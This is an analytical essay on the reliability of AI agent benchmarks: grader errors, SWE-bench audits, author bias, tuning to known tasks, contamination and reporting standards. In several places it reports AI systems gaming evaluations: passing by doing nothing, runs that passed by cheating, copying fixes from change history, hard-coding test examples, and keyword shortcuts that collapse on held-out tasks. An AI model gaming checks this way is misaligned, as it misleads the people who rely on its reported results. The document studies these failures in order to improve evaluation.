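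The do-nothing agent's score measures *b* directly, because its true success rate is zero and every success it is credited with is a false acceptance. It scores only 6% on τ-bench's retail tasks, which include fewer impossible requests. An agent that also prints the entire database into the chat scores 40% on the airline tasks, because a few of them are graded by searching for a piece of text.

These figures show how much an agent could gain, which is often more than real agents do gain. GPT-4o scored below 38% on the airline tasks, so it can't have gained 38 points by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues show that an agent could cheat on SWE-Lancer, but they don't show that any published agent did. The KernelBench figure is more worrying because it comes from re-examining programs that an AI system actually wrote.

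Graders that ignore an answer's content seem to be rare. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examined the graders of nine benchmarks and found one, ComtradeBench, that checked only the form of the output, so invented data in the right form could score as high as correct data.

An agent can also give the right answer without doing the analysis. Sediqin and colleagues traced where the values in agents' answers on Agents' Last Exam came from. They found no traceable computation behind the answer in 1 of 22 recorded passes for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Exact-match scoring can't detect this because the values are correct. Whether such a pass counts as false acceptance depends on what the score is used to show. The pass is a success if the user only needs the number, but it is weak evidence that the agent can do the analysis on new data.

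### Patches that pass their tests

Hidden tests check only the behaviour their writers thought to test. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They first found the lines of code that each fix affects and added tests that run those lines. They then had a language model write plausible but wrong versions of the developers' fix, kept those that still passed, and added tests that fail them.

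The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

That 19.8% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, whereas *b* is the share of wrong patches that pass. If the new tests are right and the old ones never reject correct work, the top agent failed 37.8% of all tasks, and the old tests accepted its incorrect patches on 16.6% of all tasks. The old tests therefore accept 44% of this agent's incorrect patches.

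The new tests may be too strict, though. One task asks for a change in how Django passes a password to a database program. The developers' version converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches leave out the conversion and pass the original test, which uses a text password, but fail a new test that uses a number. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a critic could call this a wide test of the kind OpenAI complained about. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by having a model loosen tests that depend on details of the developers' fix, but any stricter grader risks rejecting correct patches in order to catch more wrong ones.

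A patch can behave differently from the developers' patch and still be correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated tests that expose differences in behaviour between passing patches and the developers' own. Nearly half of the differences came from similar implementations that diverged in some detail. The researchers then had to judge by hand which patches were incorrect.

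A more demanding standard is whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 0.68, which is the correction formula with *b* set to zero.

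After this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Only part of that gap comes from false acceptance, where a patch passed the tests but didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Maintainers rejected other patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and the tests were never meant to measure style. The models also got one attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The result is a good reason not to read a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of issues to a professional standard", but it doesn't show that the tests are a poor check of whether the bug is fixed.

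### Two related suites, two directions

METR's maintainers reviewed 31 SWE-bench Verified patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of issues with a wrongly rejected patch runs from about 1% to 18%.

The top agent in the study by Yu and colleagues originally scored 78.8%, but stronger tests lower its score to 62.2%. If 3.7% of its original failures were really correct, its true rate would be about 63%. Even if 59.4% of them were correct, which is an extreme assumption, the true rate would be 74.8%, still below the original score. SWE-bench Verified therefore probably overstates how often strong agents fix the bug, unless a large share of the stronger tests' rejections are mistakes.

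SWE-Bench Pro, a harder suite with a similar design and 731 public tasks, seems to err the other way. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified and withdrew the recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led to the withdrawal. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigating agents then studied each one and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the suite). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the suite is broken.

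Most of these faults are overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions, which cause good work to be rejected. But the engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the suite was tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. The investigating agents put this figure at 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, both reviews found that roughly a quarter of the suite has faults that mainly cause false rejection. A separate audit of the whole suite, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

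VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve ran ten agent configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones. At these rates, the suite's score understates the success rate of any agent that solves more than 26% of the tasks. An agent that solves 60% would score 49%.

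Datacurve, which sells data, has an interest in this result because it publishes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. Its model judge also makes mistakes. The grader can't be rejecting 24% of correct work for every agent, because that would cap scores at 76%, and OpenAI reports that the best models reached 80.3% on the public tasks. Applying the correction formula to that score gives an impossible true success rate of 106%.

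One possible reason is that 30 tasks are a small sample. Another is that some newer models satisfy requirements they were never told about, perhaps because they saw the original fixes in training. OpenAI's own figures support the second explanation. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include passes on at least a third of them. Using error rates measured on one group of agents to correct another group's scores is therefore risky.

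Better grading also helps less than one might hope in ranking agents with similar scores. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, applied the stronger tests to the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passes, while neighbours in the ranking were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. The group of agents too close to the leader to separate shrank from 23 to 5, which is a real gain. But the correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise both before and after the correction.

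### Partial credit and graded scores

Partial credit reduces the effect of a single failed check. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. But the score then no longer shows how many tasks the agent finished. An agent that finishes half of its tasks and one that half-finishes all of them both get 50%, although only the first has issued any refunds. Partial credit also leaves faulty checks in place, though fewer points depend on each one.

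Dong, Zhan and Hu point out that pass-or-fail scoring also hides differences among successful runs, because a run that barely meets the standard counts the same as one that far exceeds it. Their main example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that give entries numerical scores. If a pass means matching the median human contestant, five models pass 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten agents are statistically tied. The contest scores from the same runs separate those ten into three groups.

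Their proposed score for a task first requires the work to pass a validity check. If it fails, the score is zero. Otherwise it is

*s* = log(*J* / *J*(base)) / log(*J*(ref) / *J*(base)),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Here *J* is the measured quantity, *J*(base) is a baseline and *J*(ref) is what a good human solution achieves. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert made it 4 times as fast. An agent that makes it 2 times as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. The logarithm makes the score independent of the units and gives equal credit for each doubling. The maximum stops one extraordinary result from dominating the average.

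Raising the pass mark doesn't achieve the same thing, because a pass mark only distinguishes between agents that perform near it. When Dong, Zhan and Hu required agents to match the contest winner, the newer models' scores spread out a little, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every contest.

Graded scores help less where pass-or-fail scoring still separates the agents. On MLE-bench, a suite of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring split the top ten into four groups, while graded scoring split them into three. Many tasks also have no quantity to grade, such as booking a flight, where the booking is either right or wrong. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 have a test that measures a quantity and compares it with a threshold. Dong, Zhan and Hu found no such tasks in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld and 20 from τ²-bench.

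When a task's result can be measured on a scale, a graded score can show large differences that pass-or-fail scoring misses. In a rerun of 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three times each, pass-or-fail scoring could not separate three of the models. All runs by those three passed a task about speeding up a financial calculation, but Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting point, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. Across all 13 tasks, the graded score gave only borderline evidence of a difference within one of the tied pairs, which is not surprising with three runs per task.

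A graded score still depends on the validity check. Two runs in the experiment passed by cheating, and their measured quantities stood out. A cheat that gets past the check can earn up to three times the credit of an honest solution that matches the expert, so a false acceptance can inflate results more than it would under pass-or-fail scoring.

### Model graders and human review

A language model can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, or a working program with unexpected function names, so model graders are attractive where exact matching rejects correct work. Senior SWE-Bench, described in Snorkel AI's *Opus 5 SWE-bench error analysis*, has an agent follow expert-designed instructions to write tests adapted to each solution. This allows its feature requests to be as loosely worded as real ones. However, two agents may face different tests on the same task, so some of the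 difference between their scores could come from the tests.

Model graders can be too lenient as well as too strict. Zhu and colleagues found that the model judge in WebArena accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose stored answer is "N/A". Even good models often disagree about what happened during a long agent run. In the audit by Dong, Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model read the same 150 records with the same written instructions and disagreed on 74, either about whether the failure was genuine or about its cause. Two groups of people then had to review every disagreement.

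Anthropic recommends grading with scripts where possible and models where necessary, and regularly comparing the model's verdicts with those of human experts. It also suggests letting the model answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, and judging each criterion separately. Comparisons with experts are most useful if they report *a* and *b* separately. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time could be making all its mistakes in one direction. If agents succeed about 90% of the time, a judge that passes everything would also reach about 90% agreement.

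Human judgment is the usual standard for checking other graders, but it is imperfect. The maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. They rated about 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Reviewers should be more consistent when asked only whether the bug is gone than when asked whether to merge the patch.

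Human review of every run is practical on a small suite but expensive on one with thousands of tasks. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 50 tasks, and a reviewer finds that 1 of the passes should have failed and 5 of the 20 failures should have passed. The corrected score is 34 out of 50, or 68% instead of 60%. Reviewing only the failures, as in the CORE-Bench repair, would have given 70%. The difference is small here because the grader rarely accepts bad work, but on SWE-bench Verified, where a fifth of the passes may be wrong, reviewing only the failures would move the score in the wrong direction.

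## Whether authors' own suites are weaker evidence than standard benchmarks

The author of a suite chooses the tasks and writes the grader, and either choice can move a score by ten points or more. Mistakes in these choices may help or hurt any agent in a standard benchmark, but in an author-built suite they are more likely to favour one agent, because the person making the choices usually wants that agent to win. Adding tasks or repeating runs does not correct this bias.

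### Tasks that fit the agent

Authors can favour their own agent without meaning to. People who build an agent for office work give it tools for the requests they expect, and the same requests come to mind when they write the tests.

Suppose two agents each pass 60% of all office requests. The author's agent passes 80% of the half that suits its tools and 40% of the rest, while its rival passes 60% of both halves. If the author draws 80% of the suite's tasks from the half that suits the agent's tools, the expected scores are 72% and 60%, a 12-point lead for an agent that is no better than its rival across all requests.

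The most direct experiments use test questions written by language models. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that a model tends to do better on a test it wrote, and that this advantage alone can flip a ranking. The bias grows when the same model also grades the answers. Tests written by frontier models mostly ranked three open-source models consistently and with little bias, but the bias was significant when the frontier models ranked each other. If human authors are similar, an author's suite may favor the author's own agents but still compare other people's agents fairly.

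A model that grades its own runs can also be biased toward them. In *K-Bench* (2026), a suite of real requests to scientific agents, three models judge the runs, and two of them are also among the models tested. For each of these two, the researchers measured how much higher it scored its own runs than everyone else's, then subtracted the corresponding gap in the other judges' scores. The remainder was 0.11 points for Grok 4.5 and 0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose figure is about twice the gap between first and second place. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge overall, so checking its average strictness would not have revealed this bias.

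### Tuning on the tasks that get reported

Developers usually run their own suite many times while building an agent, and they change the agent in response to failures. After enough changes, the score partly measures how thoroughly they have fixed failures on those particular tasks. *Held-out tasks*, which nobody saw or used during development, show how much of the improvement carries over to new tasks.

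Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued early on, in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), that agent benchmarks lacked held-out test sets. They argue that this problem is worse for agents than for language models alone, because a developer can write knowledge of the test tasks directly into the scaffold. In principle, a table of stored answers would score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

"AI Agents That Matter" argues that held-out tasks should differ more from the development tasks when the claim about an agent is broader. An agent that only books flights should be tested under changed conditions, such as a redesigned website, while a general web-browsing agent should be tested on kinds of tasks it has not seen before. Of the 17 agent benchmarks the paper reviewed, only five had a suitable held-out set or a stated plan for one. Seven had no held-out set and no sign of a plan to add one.

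Developers can tune an agent to a standard benchmark if its tasks are public. STeP, for example, led the leaderboard of WebArena, a standard benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of six websites. It scored 35.8%, more than 10 points above the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a Reddit user's profile, for instance, STeP adds a set ending to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its address format. This design was reasonable for the developers' stated aim of combining procedures for tasks known in advance, but a buyer who took 35.8% as a measure of general web skill would be misled.

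*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between scores on development tasks and held-out ones, with AI coding agents as the developers. In ten of its 25 tasks, a coding agent must build a new agent from a written requirement, with two example cases to test on. The finished agent is then scored on six held-out cases. Of 50 such builds, 11 scored at least 90 on the examples at the end of development, but those 11 averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

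Tuning explains only part of that 80-point gap. One of the 11 high scorers had hard-coded its two examples. But the held-out cases deliberately test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so an incomplete agent fails them even if it wasn't tuned to the examples. Many of the new agents also didn't work at all. Across the 50 builds, 58% of the held-out attempts that Wang and colleagues traced failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

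AgentSWE has a cleaner comparison in five other tasks, where the coding agent improves an existing agent for a public benchmark and the development and held-out tasks come from the same pool. Over 25 attempts, the average gain was 13.1 points on the development tasks and 1.8 points on the held-out ones, about 86% less. The worst case was on PinchBench, a suite of office and research tasks. A coding agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the score by 59.4 points on 20 development tasks but lowered it by 15.1 on 40 held-out ones. The coding agent had written code that looked for keywords in a request and applied a ready-made plan for the types of task it had already seen.

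Human developers may be more careful than these coding agents, or may tune for months instead of hours, so the 86% is not an estimate for published agents. But it shows that only a small part of a gain on a few dozen tasks may be real.

Evidence from older fields suggests that tuning does less harm than people fear. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that thousands of papers had used. Scores dropped on the new images, but models that had improved on the old test mostly improved on the new one too. A study of many machine-learning competitions also found little substantial overfitting.

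Test set size probably explains much of the difference. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of only 0.3 points, and a developer can gain little by selecting lucky results. On 50 tasks, with a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points.

### Reporting the best of several versions

Suppose a team tries ten versions of an agent on 50 tasks, all ten are equally good, and each score has an independent error of 7 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will look about

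1.54 × 7 = 10.8 points

better than it is. Nobody has to tune anything for this to happen.

In practice the versions attempt the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises all ten scores together without making any of them stand out. If the errors of any two versions have correlation *r*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). In the earlier example of agents A and B, pairing reduced the standard error of their difference from 9.5 points to 6.5, which implies an *r* of about 0.5.

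| Versions tried | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 17.6 | 12.4 |

When versions differ only slightly, their errors are more closely correlated and the inflation is smaller. But readers can't correct for it even roughly unless the authors say how many versions they tried.

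Choosing the version with the highest score is still sensible because versions differ in quality. If their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 7 points and the independent errors do too, the winner's score will be about 15 points above the average version's. Half of that lead reflects a higher true pass rate and the other half is error, so it is a mistake to publish the winning score as an estimate of the winner's ability. Running the winner on held-out tasks removes this inflation, but rerunning it on the same tasks removes only the part caused by run-to-run variation.

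The same problem affects claims about a method of building agents. In AgentSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol extended the same tutoring agent three times under identical conditions, and the resulting agents scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on held-out cases. A paper that reported only the third score might be right about that agent, but it would badly overstate what the method usually produces.

### Less effort on the rivals

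Authors know their own agent better than their rivals' agents. As a result, according to Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, authors typically look for a bug when their new method does unexpectedly badly, but accept the number when a rival does badly.

Their paper has some of the best measurements of author bias, though it studied a different field, methods for preparing data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For 19 pairs of methods, they compared the paper that introduced the newer method with later papers whose authors had developed neither. The newer method won in 18 of the 19 introducing papers (94.7%) but in only 64.3% of 77 later comparisons. New methods were usually better, but much less often than their inventors reported.

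Buchka and colleagues didn't search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a method. The comparisons also overlap too much for ordinary confidence intervals. Still, the gap is large and consistent with an earlier survey. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) found that papers often reported their new method as better than existing ones and never as worse.

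There is less evidence about agents, but it supports the same conclusion. For *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues reran published agents five times each. Many published scores were higher than the best rerun, and some published baseline scores were lower than the worst. A published score from just another run under the same conditions would beat all five reruns only one time in six. Bugs explain some of the differences. The developers of STeP and of another agent, LATS, had counted some wrong results as correct. They had also left out tasks, eight for STeP and one for LATS.

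Kapoor and colleagues also found that papers compared their agents with baselines that were too weak. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they tried a simple method that calls the model again, up to five times, if its program fails the example tests, increasing the randomness slightly each time. This method was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents they tested, one of which, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much. They knew of no paper that had compared its new agent with this method. Without that comparison, a paper can report a real improvement over its baseline but attribute it to the wrong part of the agent's design.

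Differences in effort can be as small as one instruction. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, discloses that Astra received an extra message on the coding suite FrontierCode, asking for clean code without unnecessary test files. OpenAI took the message from its coding product and says it did not optimise it for the suite. OpenAI also says that each score is the maximum over the effort settings, which is a mild form of reporting the best of several versions.

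### Agents with both kinds of score

The best test of author bias would run the same agents under the same conditions on their makers' suite and on a standard benchmark of similar work. Few such comparisons exist. The Astra announcement comes fairly close, because it lists internal suites beside outside ones and includes scores for Anthropic's rival models. The table shows Astra's lead over two of those models on the three internal work suites and on the individual coding benchmarks.

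| Suite | Lead over Claude Fable 5 | Lead over Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal design tasks | 14.2 points | – |
| Internal data science tasks | 6.2 | – |
| Internal database migration tasks | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13.4 | 2.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | −0.2 | 2.4 |

Astra's results don't show that OpenAI's internal suites favour its model. Its average lead over Fable 5 is 11.3 points on those suites and 4.3 on the others, which is consistent with author bias. But the internal leads are well within the range of its leads on outside suites in the same announcement, which include 24 points on AutomationBench and 43 on Terminal-Bench Science. A reader's impression of the two models depends heavily on which results they see. On an index that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several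 tests, Fable 5 was 0.9 points ahead of Astra.

In one case, an internal suite gave a far lower and more informative score than the standard benchmark. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new version using vulnerabilities discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on the new version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

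Both makers and outsiders have measured how well web agents perform. By early 2025, makers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a standard benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on their own suite, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. At least two people judged every run. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, scored 61%. Of the five newer agents, only Operator and one version of Claude beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

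Several things changed at once, so the drop doesn't measure author bias alone. Online-Mind2Web is harder. A program that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues also told the agents not to use Google and replaced automatic judges with human ones. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), which argues for a standard procedure for running WebVoyager, cites disagreement of 20% to 40% between the benchmark's automatic graders and people. The new test was also not entirely neutral, because some of its authors had helped create SeeAct.

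Scores under the same benchmark name may cover different tasks. *WebSight* (2025) reports 68% for its web agent on 50 WebVoyager tasks. Skyvern, the maker of a rival agent, had chosen those tasks by removing ones that were no longer possible. The paper lists this score in the same table as scores on the full benchmark, where impossible tasks count as failures. With 34 passes in 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 54% to 79%, which includes the scores of five of the eight other agents in the table.

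The same table lists Operator at 61%, 7 points behind WebSight. That figure probably comes from the wrong benchmark, since 61% is Operator's score on Online-Mind2Web and OpenAI had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager.

### What authors know about the work

The best argument for author-built suites is that a standard benchmark may not test the relevant work. In *Bad benchmarks and evals*, the programmer Dan Luu looks through the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, for ones that resemble Luu's own work. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on 57 tasks, worse on 22 and the same on 34. If the two models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. But only about one of the 113 tasks resembled anything Luu had done in the past year, so the result is of little use for deciding which model Luu should use.

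Luu adds that another public benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, gives different results. GPT-5.5 seems to score level with the newer Claude Fable 5 on DeepSWE, while Opus 4.8 scores higher than the newer GPT-5.6 on Senior SWE-Bench. Both are standard benchmarks of software work, and a programmer has no obvious way to know which to believe without testing some tasks of their own.

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi and Poon, 2026) describes how Meta builds suites for its own programmers. An AI agent searches the company's finished code changes for possible tasks, assembles a candidate suite, and runs models of known relative strength on it. If a stronger model doesn't beat a weaker one, the agent looks for the reason and revises its searches or instructions. People review the work at set points. Meta has used the method to make suites for five groups of developers.

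Shahidi and Poon tested whether bad suites would fail these checks. A deliberately trivial suite failed, as did suites with five different broken graders. When they shuffled the models' labels to remove any true order, candidates passed in at most 1.4% of simulations.

The checks risk being circular, because a suite revised until strong models win will tend to confirm existing opinions about those models. Shahidi and Poon reduce that risk by testing the finished suites on configurations they had not used to build them. The suites correctly ranked Claude Opus 4.7 at high effort above the same model at low effort. They call the checks necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. Passing them shows that a suite can detect a known difference, but a team comparing its own agent with a rival's doesn't know in advance which is better.

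Authors can also keep their tasks private. A public benchmark loses value when its problems or answers enter models' training data. This *contamination* is part of the reason the best-known coding benchmark became less useful.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

After OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the best scores rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and 97% by September 2026. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, where anyone can read the bug reports and the fixes.

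In February 2026, OpenAI described an experiment to measure how much three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) had memorized. For every problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the fix and the tests and had it question the models for up to 15 turns, with the freedom to change its approach after each answer. Another model rated how much specific information the answers revealed, and the strongest cases were checked again to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the solution itself.

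All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one problem given only its ID. Claude recalled a four-line change and the programmer's comment word for word.

This shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how many of the 500 problems they had memorized or how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. In one of them, the hidden tests require an option that the description never mentions, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the option from a later version of the software. If memory explains all 31 solutions, it raised the model's score by up to 6.2 points.

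Because of this and the flawed tests described earlier, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other companies to do the same. It argued for benchmarks with tasks that experts write in private, such as GDPVal, where trained reviewers grade the work. GDPVal is OpenAI's own benchmark, so following its advice would replace a test that outsiders can inspect with one that depends more on trust in its maker.

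OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in the meantime, but withdrew that advice in July after the audit described earlier. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers build specifically to test models.

Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying the answer from a project's change history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that when DeepSWE replaced it, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in that index, while OpenAI's own published figure for the model was 58.6%. Differences in tasks or set-up may explain the gap,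 but readers who saw either number would have thought it was a standard result.

Companies now differ in whether they report SWE-bench Verified scores. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the companies' documents shows that Anthropic still reported a score for Claude Fable 5 (95.0%), but it has none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra have no SWE-bench scores of any kind. They give results from newer public suites such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE, indexes from Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's internal tests. The research group Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 problems, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

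### Safeguards that make an author's suite comparable

Held-out tasks are the easiest protection against tuning and against picking a version that scored well by chance. They work only if the authors set them aside before development and use them once, at the end. If a team checks ten versions on the held-out tasks and publishes the best result, its score is as inflated as it would be without them. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* keeps 50 of its 100 tasks private, so outsiders can study the public half, but it is harder to tune on the rest.

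A small held-out set can reveal only severe tuning. If an agent passes about 60% of tasks in both a development set and a held-out set of 50 tasks each, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 9.8 points. A gap of 5 points could therefore easily be due to chance, but AgentSWE's gap of 80 points would be clear even in sets this small.

Held-out tasks from the same author also keep that author's habits, and they probably favour the same tools and use the same grader. *Bad Genius* (2026) studies systems in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a scaffold to raise its score. It argues that such a system can learn a pattern in how the benchmark presents or scores its tasks, and that the agent then does well on held-out tasks too because they share the pattern. The airline tasks in τ-bench have a shortcut of this kind, since an agent that does nothing passes every impossible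 request, including any that the authors hold out.

Outside replication deals with more of these problems if the outsiders are neutral. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) defines a neutral study as one whose authors prefer none of the methods and, at least as a group, have about equal experience with each. A direct competitor fails that definition as clearly as the agent's own makers do. Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard is closer to it, because the same team runs every model with the same software and publishes the full logs. Outsiders who only rerun the author's tasks can correct for a lucky score or weak effort on rivals, but they also need to add tasks of their own, because the author's tasks will still suit the author's agent.

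Strong baselines can show whether an improvement comes from the new design. At a minimum, authors should include the same model in a simple scaffold with the same retry limit, and they should tune each rival system as carefully as their own. Asking the rivals' developers to supply the settings is an easy way to do this.

If authors run every agent on a public benchmark as well as their own suite, readers can check the set-up by seeing whether the rival agents score about what others have measured. A rival that scores 20 points below its usual result was probably badly configured, which also casts doubt on its score on the private suite. DeepSWE is a reasonable benchmark for this check on coding agents at present. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch, and Epoch AI records results from a common scaffold, with four runs of the full suite for each configuration. It will need replacing when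 models have been trained on its answers or can solve nearly all of its tasks.

A standard benchmark should not replace the author's own suite, because the two may disagree for good reasons. An agent for tax forms may lead by 15 points on tax tasks and have no lead on general office work because it is specialised. Outsiders can test that explanation with new tax tasks. If the agent keeps its lead on those tasks against properly configured rivals, the author's result is better evidence for someone choosing tax software than any general benchmark score. With no held-out tasks and no outside check, a lead of a few points on the author's own 50 tasks is weak evidence that the agent is better at all. A drop like Astra's from 100% to 39% needs fewer safeguards against bias, because OpenAI had no reason to make its own model look worse.

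## What should be reported before a result is trusted

Held-out tasks, repeated runs and grader checks help readers only if the authors report them. Since 2025, several groups have published reporting rules, and they mostly agree that a report should state what the evaluation measures, describe the set-up and give the uncertainty. They say much less about how much evidence a particular claim needs. That matters for a small suite, because whether 40 tasks are enough depends on the claim.

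### What the existing rules ask for

Zhu and colleagues' 2025 checklist for people who build and use agent benchmarks is mostly about sound tasks and graders, but 13 items cover reporting. Authors should publish the tasks and the evaluation software, and protect the tasks against contamination. They should say which ability the benchmark measures and why its tasks measure it. If flaws remain, authors should describe them, explain what was done about them, and estimate their effect on the scores. They should report results with a measure of statistical significance, suitable baselines, and guidance on interpretation.

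The estimate of remaining flaws is probably the hardest of these to supply. Readers can correct a score if they know how many correct answers the grader rejected in a hand-checked sample, but not if they are only warned that it may reject some. Zhu and colleagues recommend sampling when checking everything is impractical.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft released for public comment in January 2026, describes voluntary practices for evaluating language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's reporting guidance. Evaluators should quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for each task as well as averages. NIST lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as an emerging practice.

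NIST's February summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and asks evaluators to say which they are reporting. It also demonstrates a regression model that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This approach can give narrower confidence intervals, but it relies on extra assumptions that are hard to test with 40 tasks from one team.

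*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends choosing the number of test items with a power analysis where possible, running each item several times, and comparing a model grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. It also recommends keeping full logs and reading transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs. The guide formally excludes agents, as well as evaluations that the evaluators built themselves, so it doesn't cover a team testing its agent on its own 40 tasks. But the network acknowledges that many of the practices also apply to agents.

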